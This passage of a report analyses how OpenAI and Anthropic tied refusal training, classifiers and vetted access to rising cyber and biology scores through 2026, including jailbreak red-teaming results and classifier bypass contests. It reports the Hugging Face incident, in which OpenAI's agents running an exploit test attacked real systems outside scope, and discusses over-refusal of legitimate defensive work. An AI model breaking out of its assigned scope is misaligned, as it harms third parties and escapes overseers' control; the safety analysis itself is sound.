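The model's own refusals still mattered for the riskiest work. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of higher-risk security requests even under Daybreak, an access programme that removed the system-level cyber guardrails for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95%. The gap suggests that most of the general model's caution on these requests came from training, and that vetted defenders needed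 a differently trained model as well as fewer system-level guardrails.

### Whether the scores led to the training

Rising capability probably influenced the cyber training, but mostly before any model was rated High. The malware rules for codex-1 came before the steep rise in scores. GPT-5.2's broader training followed the November results by only a few weeks, so OpenAI had probably started work on it before those results, perhaps when GPT-5-Codex improved on both main tests in September. GPT-5.3-Codex's own results probably didn't cause its refusal training, which continued an approach from December.

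OpenAI's December post supports this account by presenting safety training as part of the company's preparation for models at the High level. The reason it gives is general and does not link any particular score to a particular change. The statement about GPT-5.5 is much more specific, but it explains monitoring and access better than it explains refusals.

The content of the training only partly matches the tests. The cyber range includes stealing login details and chaining exploits, so including both in the refusal policy is consistent with a response to those results. But none of the three tests centres on writing malware, and OpenAI had sufficient reason to refuse malware requests as soon as it sold a coding agent, since criminals could misuse even a mediocre one.

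The changes after February 2026 are the hardest to explain as a direct response to rising scores. As capability increased from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5, OpenAI tried to reduce unnecessary refusals and imposed new restrictions through monitoring and vetting. The test results may still have affected the training indirectly, because stronger safeguards around the model made it safer to let it answer more requests.

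## August to December 2026: GPT-6 Astra's Critical cyber rating and stricter refusals

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It put more work into the model's own refusals than it had for GPT-5.6, when it mostly strengthened the monitors around the model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, but the rating may not fully explain the change, because a serious accident that summer gave OpenAI a separate reason to tighten its safeguards.

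### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, unaided, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's older tests were not useful for this decision because recent models had scored close to the maximum on them. OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench and adopted tests that mostly involve finding or exploiting flaws in real software. The table shows the main results, including those from two tests by the security firm Irregular. Astra's ExploitGym score comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

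| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working exploits | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in the parts of browsers that run web pages' code | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
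| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks, at least once each | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded on this version 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. During testing, Astra also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about.

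The expert assessments come closest to what the Critical definition describes. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In 29 hours, it found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack. The specialists later noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

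Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The first Critical condition also refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described complete attacks on only two. The rating is still a reasonable judgement, because tests like these show the least a model can do. The evidence is much stronger than for the first High ratings, which OpenAI had called precautionary. This time OpenAI said it believed the model met the threshold.

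### Changes to the training

OpenAI updated its policy on cyber requests to take better account of agents, which can do harm through their actions, such as scanning a stranger's network, without writing anything objectionable. Since releasing GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI had been adding training environments for this problem. It built them from records of users' real cyber work and trained the model on its actions in them as well as its words.

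The largest measured improvement was in resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks for its adversarial training. It tested several models on a fixed set of these attacks, without any monitors, to measure the training's effect.

| Share of jailbreak attempts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
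| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Moderate violence | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| *Cyber rating* | *High* | *Critical* | *High* | *High* |

On cyber requests, the share of attacks that worked fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The 95% confidence intervals for their refusal rates are far apart (53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

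The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had the attackers write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. Astra had also trained against some of the same attackers. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it published only the combined score. Even if all of Astra's failures came from this held-out attacker, Astra would have refused 83% of that attacker's prompts. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns, and OpenAI had used none of those attackers in training.

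Results without a jailbreak were less clear. OpenAI scores cyber safety from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe). From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the average score fell from 0.983 to 0.970 on prompts from real chats but rose from 0.985 to 0.997 on the new, more realistic agent tasks. Astra therefore improved on agent tasks, where OpenAI had concentrated its training, and may have become slightly worse in plain conversation, though both differences are small.

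OpenAI also had four private firms attack the complete product and told them which layer had blocked their attacks. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model's hacking ability usable. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Because these tests included the monitors, they provide little evidence about the effect of the training alone.

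### A boundary that depends on the account

In GPT-5's safe-completion training, the graders received only the prompt and the final answer, so two people who sent the same prompt should have got the same kind of help regardless of their past behavior. Astra also learned a second, stricter boundary, which OpenAI applies to accounts it assesses as higher risk. For those accounts, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests that the standard policy allows.

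The risk assessment comes from outside the model, but training determines how the model responds to it. If Astra's reward still works like GPT-5's, the safety score must now depend on the setting as well as on the prompt and the answer. The same explanation of a software flaw could receive a full safety score under the standard boundary and zero under the stricter one.

If an administrator asks whether an outsider could exploit her login page, Astra can review the code and help her fix it under the standard boundary. But if she spent the previous week asking for large-scale scans of her company's servers, and OpenAI's monitors marked her account as risky, Astra might refuse the same question, even though the best answer hasn't changed.

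This again relies partly on judging the user, which safe completion was meant to make less important. OpenAI had moved away from guessing intent because it was guessing from the wording of a single prompt, which is easy to change. An account's history is better evidence because it can show repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for flaws at scale, even when someone has split the project into harmless-looking questions.

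However, a new account has no history, and an attacker can take over a trusted one. OpenAI includes stolen accounts among the threats it plans for. It also concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool" that may hinder valuable defensive work. OpenAI can add monitoring, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account. It reported a safety score of 0.977 for the stricter boundary in biology but gave no equivalent score for cybersecurity, so it is hard to judge how reliably the model follows the cyber boundary.

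### What defenders can do

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the standard version of Astra reviews code for security problems and writes patches, but refuses more advanced requests such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. A security team with hundreds of reported flaws needs these programs to decide what to fix first, but an attacker could use them to break in.

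Vetted defenders can do much more through Daybreak Blue, a level of OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI measured how often each model completed defensive tasks with and without it.

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

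With Daybreak Blue access, both models completed all tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which were outside the programme's purpose.

In the table's standard columns, Astra was only slightly more restrictive than GPT-5.6 Sol, which already refused or blocked nearly all exploit creation. The Critical rating therefore took little of this work away from ordinary users. The main change was that the restrictions became harder to bypass.

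OpenAI nevertheless expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". At first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must verify their identity and turn on stronger account security. OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing.

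In November OpenAI trained another version of Astra for this kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the new model to selected customers in Daybreak Red, a more restricted level of the programme.

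GPT-6 Cyber has the same Critical rating as Astra, the public version, but OpenAI trained it to do work that Astra refuses. A high capability score can therefore be a reason to train a public model to refuse more and a model limited to vetted users to help more.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the Hugging Face incident to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems while running ExploitGym, the hacking test. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were responsible, that Astra was not involved, and that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Soon afterwards, it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical cyber rating.

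OpenAI has said it applied lessons from the incident to its approach to safety. It also wrote that it had "since" strengthened Astra's safeguards, and its first example was training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. On a quick reading, these statements suggest that the incident was the reason for the new refusals.

In the incident, OpenAI had told the models to develop exploits for a test, and they attacked a target outside it. A model that refused every malicious request could still have done the same, because no malicious user was involved. To prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself, OpenAI trained Astra to respect restrictions and stay within its assigned scope, isolated its test environments and added monitoring that can stop an agent partway through a task.

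The incident could still have affected the refusal training indirectly. It showed OpenAI's leaders what its models could do to a real company and delayed Astra's release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company had first paused everything and then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe. OpenAI may have spent some of that time on refusals, but it has not said so.

### How much the rating explains

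The timing only partly supports the idea that the rating caused these changes. OpenAI said on 18 August that Astra might be Critical and confirmed the rating on 1 September, two days before the release. But at least part of the programme came before Astra's results, since OpenAI had begun adding the new practice environments after GPT-5.5 in April and was using GPT-Red by GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave no start date for the stricter boundary.

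OpenAI stated its reason more clearly than it had for earlier models. After describing Astra's Critical abilities, it wrote, "Accordingly, we significantly strengthened our protections" against harmful cyber actions. Those protections covered monitoring and access as well as training. But OpenAI also listed the adjustable refusal boundary among the safeguards it designed for the jump in cyber capability, which links the rating to a specific change in how the model responds.

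The content of the training is harder to explain by cyber results alone. Those results could explain the practice environments, since OpenAI's tests had shown that models could do harm by acting on their own as well as by giving advice. They explain the jailbreak results less well. Refusals rose far more for biology and violence than for cybersecurity, although Astra's biology rating stayed at High and the Preparedness Framework has no category for violence. Refusals also rose sharply in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI rated no higher than their predecessors. OpenAI seems to have found a better general method for resisting jailbreaks and applied it to a whole family of models.

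OpenAI also had good reasons to develop such a method without Astra's scores. The UK AI Security Institute had broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI's own attackers got past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals in 41% of attempts. OpenAI had a commercial motive too. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to reassure governments about their models while preparing to go public. This could explain why OpenAI emphasized its caution so much, but it explains the details of the training poorly.

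The Critical rating most likely raised the standard that Astra's refusals had to meet before release, while the methods came largely from work already under way. Under the framework, OpenAI had to judge the safeguards sufficient both during development and before launch. A refusal rate of 59% under attack would have left the monitors to catch many harmful requests to a model that could attack hardened systems unaided.

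### GPT-6.2 Astra and the cryptography findings

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. It rated both Critical in cybersecurity, EconoTimes reported, whereas it had rated GPT-6 Sol only High in September. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Sol as OpenAI's main model for everyday work, so safeguards that OpenAI first built for its most powerful model now matter for many more users.

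*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the safety report, lists safety training and jailbreak resistance separately from real-time monitoring in its outline, so refusals remain a safeguard in their own right. One documented correction to the new Astra's refusals concerned biology and followed tests by SecureBio.

Training is also a defence against people copying a model's skills. In adversarial distillation, someone collects a model's answers and, if possible, its reasoning, then trains another model on them. The copy might learn to hack without learning to refuse. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, lists model training among the company's defences and gives cyber safety as a reason to protect the exact text of a model's reasoning. A model may therefore need to withhold its reasoning even when it can safely give the answer.

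The most recent capability result concerns cryptography, the mathematics that secures data on the internet. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings.

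Both companies also promised more safeguards, on the models they sell and those they use internally, to stop anyone from using the models to devise new ways of breaking common encryption. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026) reported that they were speeding up this work. The companies' statement does not mention training, so they could keep the promise through new refusals, monitors or tighter access.

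The safeguards were promised after the findings and address the same risk, so the link between a capability result and a response is unusually direct. It is unknown whether the response will include refusal training. Such training would be difficult to do well, because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and a request that leads to an attack might look like an ordinary question about number theory. Cryptographers also test their systems by trying to break them. The two companies defend that practice in the same statement, writing that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A model that refused all such work would also refuse to help the people who find weaknesses in time to fix them.

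## Anthropic, Google and xAI: similar results, different responses

OpenAI responded to rising biology and cyber scores partly by retraining its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw similar results but put its main new protections in separate systems around the model. In early 2025, it was training a model to refuse less while that model's biology results were becoming more worrying.

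### Fewer refusals in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, more than five months before OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5. Earlier Claude models had refused some requests that only sounded harmful. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives the example of a question about which buildings in the video game Minecraft would cause the most casualties if destroyed. An over-cautious model declines to advise on harming others, "including in video games".

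To correct this, Anthropic generated prompts of varying harmfulness and several answers to each. Classifiers judged whether each answer refused, whether it broke Anthropic's policies and how useful it was. Anthropic then paired the answers and marked one of each pair as better, using two rules:

- If at least one answer broke the policies, prefer the one that broke them least.
- If neither did, prefer the more helpful answer that refused less.

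Anthropic used these pairs to train a preference model, which learns to score answers as the rules would.

Anthropic's rules have a similar aim to safe completions but treat mild violations differently. OpenAI's reward can score a very useful answer that slightly breaks the policy above a fully safe one. Anthropic's rules always rank the safe answer higher, even if it is a bare refusal. In practice the difference may be smaller, because a preference model only approximates the rules it learned from.

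Anthropic tested the result on a set of prompts it had collected separately from the training prompts. It counted a refusal as unnecessary if a very helpful reference model could answer the same prompt without breaking the policies.

| Type of response | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer within policy | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Appropriate refusal | 52.3% | 51.3% |
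| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Policy violation | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Unnecessary refusals fell by 45%, or by 31% when the model reasoned at length before answering. Policy violations tripled, though they stayed rare. These figures cover all subjects together, so they don't show what happened in biology.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved in every area of dangerous capability that Anthropic tested, and gave people some uplift in trials that used proxy tasks for weapons work. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, so it sped up its work on targeted classifiers and monitoring. It also saw the model's greater willingness to engage as a reason for more monitoring. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse less even as its dangerous capabilities grew, and relied on other safeguards to compensate.

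### Claude Opus 4 and the biology trial

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, ties measured capabilities to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, all Anthropic models had the baseline set, ASL-2. A model needs ASL-3, which strengthens protection against misuse and theft, if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold is similar to OpenAI's High threshold, except that Anthropic compares the model with the tools available in 2023 instead of 2021.

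To test whether Claude Opus 4 had reached that point, Anthropic ran a controlled trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and its smaller companion, Sonnet 4, gives the results.

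| Group | Average score | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic's threat analysis put the acceptable limit for uplift at 2.8 times, and significant additional risk at five times or more. Opus 4 was below the limit, but the groups were too small for the difference to be conclusive. If the averages lay at the far ends of their stated margins, the true uplift could be from about 1.3 to 6.3 times. Every participant also made critical errors, and Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a weak substitute for an attempt to carry one out.

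Results on other tests were mixed. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 capability. On the other it scored 0.72, which meant more testing was needed. Biodefence specialists saw substantially more risk in some of the steps to making a weapon. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

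Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it did not say that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had decided to give its next most advanced model these protections whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to improve them through use. Results from the earlier model therefore prompted this work, much as OpenAI's forecasts prompted its work before ChatGPT agent.

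The link between the results and the safeguards is nevertheless unusually clear, because Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together but gave only Opus 4 the stronger protections. Sonnet 4 showed less uplift and kept the ASL-2 protections. The launch date, policy and commercial pressures were the same for both models, so they don't explain the difference.

### Classifiers instead of new refusal training

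Anthropic's new measures against misuse were:

- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time and can block them
- slower monitoring that looks for jailbreaks afterwards
- rewards for people who report jailbreaks
- searches of public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation
- procedures for fixing jailbreaks quickly
- exemptions from the classifiers for vetted customers

Refusal training was not among the measures that ASL-3 added. Anthropic's announcement listed training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests among the ASL-2 measures, which already applied to every Claude model. Refusals remained part of Opus 4's defence. Anthropic tested the model throughout fine-tuning and passed problems to the people training it, so its refusals may also have changed, but the company reported no such change specific to biology.

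Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of clearly forbidden requests. This was lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 98.96%, partly because Opus 4 was more capable in biology. The ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated the biology prompts with them on. OpenAI did much the same a year later with GPT-5.5 Instant.

The classifiers are themselves language models. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses and uses that might be legitimate but bear on its threat model. It generated example prompts and answers for each group, then trained the classifiers to tell the groups apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The biology results therefore led to new safety training, but for the classifiers rather than the model that had produced the results.

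### How well the classifiers held up

The classifiers were hard to get past, though much of the evidence comes from earlier versions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) records that 339 participants in a public contest got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four succeeded on all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours each. Anthropic warned that the deployed versions could be weaker because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms. In an automated test before the release, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.

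Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak would be much use. It divided 24 novices into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

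This experiment is more informative than OpenAI's hour-long quizzes with ChatGPT agent because its third group shows that an unprotected model did help with the task. It suggests that a jailbreak can get a model to answer but make its answers worse. The experiment had eight people in each group and tested only one jailbreak, so it can't show that this usually happens, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming it does.

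The classifiers also blocked 72.3% of the questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5 Thinking, which relied more on its training, rarely refused questions of this kind. However, blocking this broadly can hinder legitimate work, because the test excludes clearly hazardous information and a virologist troubleshooting an ordinary experiment might well ask something similar.

### Mythos and Fable

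Anthropic used the same approach when its models became very good at hacking. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under its Project Glasswing programme. Because the public had no access, Anthropic didn't need to train the model to refuse the public's requests.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice and an answer instead of a refusal. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this is supposed to be safe because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the cyber classifiers.

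Anthropic cited its test results as the reason for these safeguards. Mythos-class models could find and exploit software flaws and carry out several stages of an attack, so Anthropic designed the classifiers to cover the whole range of offensive work. With the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tests, though nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in that experiment. Outside testers working for rewards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

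Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block to most biology and chemistry requests, partly because of a test on a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than software built for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic linked a specific change to a capability result here, but the change was again in the classifiers.

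Anthropic's results show little sign that the model's own refusals changed much. The company reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to its earlier models in tests of how they respond to prompts, and that classifiers reduced Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks to about the level of Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was about as unlikely as Opus 4.8 to cooperate with misuse. Vetted users therefore got a model with fewer external restrictions, but not a helpful-only model.

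In later releases, Anthropic adjusted its safeguards to each model's abilities. Claude Sonnet 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Although Fable 5.1 was stronger than Fable 5, Anthropic let it do some vulnerability discovery while still blocking the riskier exchanges it had blocked for Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the safety report, found no meaningful change in the report's summary of the training. Biological capability had risen again. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce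 the work their teams did with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that this did not reach its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked how many days would have reached it.

On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, which gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards hinder ordinary researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. The loss is very small for science in general but probably much larger in virology or protein design, where Anthropic published a score only for Mythos.

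Governments can also force a developer to restrict access. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the US government's approval.

### Google and xAI

Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, said much less about how they responded. Google sets early warning thresholds below the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework so it can prepare safeguards in time. In spring 2025, Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had reached the early warning threshold for cyber uplift. Google planned to test more often and speed up its mitigations.

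In August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reasons for longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached Google's early warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google also found that Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not link the two findings, and a general rise in refusals could have many causes.

xAI's model card for Grok 4, from the same month, showed the model outscoring human experts on several biology tests. The safeguard it described for biological and chemical weapons was a filter that rejects dangerous requests before the model answers them. xAI's risk framework set a target for the system as a whole, which was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A filter can meet such a target without any change to the model's own refusals.

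These 2025 documents do not attribute a change in refusal training to a biology or cyber score. Both companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests and may have changed that training without explaining why, so the documents do not show whether the scores influenced it.

### Training the restriction in or adding it outside

Anthropic's experience shows that a worrying result need not change the tested model's training. Whether training should change depends largely on the kind of request. Separate layers of safeguards seem better at stopping a narrow set of catastrophic requests, while training is better for the many requests where a partial answer would be useful and safe.

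Jailbreaks are the starting argument for adding other safeguards to trained refusals. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 safeguards report that widely known universal jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most models then available. With a classifier, the attacker has to defeat a second system. The classifier also reads the answer, so it can catch a dangerous one even if the prompt looked innocent. But layers can fail together, as the UK institute showed with GPT-5.5, and trained refusals can improve a great deal, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

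Classifiers that run separately from the model can also stop working. Anthropic regards a period when its output classifiers are down and harmful answers get through as somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak is available. Someone who steals the model's weights can also run the model without the classifiers, which is one reason ASL-3 includes stronger security. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief could remove them by fine-tuning. Refusal training matters more for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot make users run a filter.

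For legitimate users, the main drawback of a classifier is that it can usually only allow an exchange, block it or send it elsewhere, whereas a trained model can give a safe completion. Fable 5's rerouting is a good compromise, since the student with poor bacteriophage yields would still get a probably adequate answer from Opus 4.8. A scientist designing a gene therapy would lose much more. Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average covers all users, most of whom never ask about virology. It admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal because it had chosen to release the model quickly.

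Layers are clearly faster to update. Anthropic could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deploying it sometimes took days. In a test on about 16,000 attack prompts, training a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. False alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so a quick fix can make the system worse for biologists. Retraining the main model usually takes longer and may disturb its other behaviour. It need not be very slow, since OpenAI restored GPT-6.2 Astra's biology refusals in under three weeks, most likely through further training.

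Separate layers also make vetted access simpler. Anthropic can exempt a hospital or a security team from certain classifiers, keep monitoring it, and turn the classifiers back on if it sees misuse. OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved defenders because so much of GPT-5.6 Sol's caution was trained in. But an attacker who steals an exempted customer's access key also gets past the classifiers, leaving only the model's own refusals and the monitoring. Anthropic therefore requires these customers to take security measures and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys.
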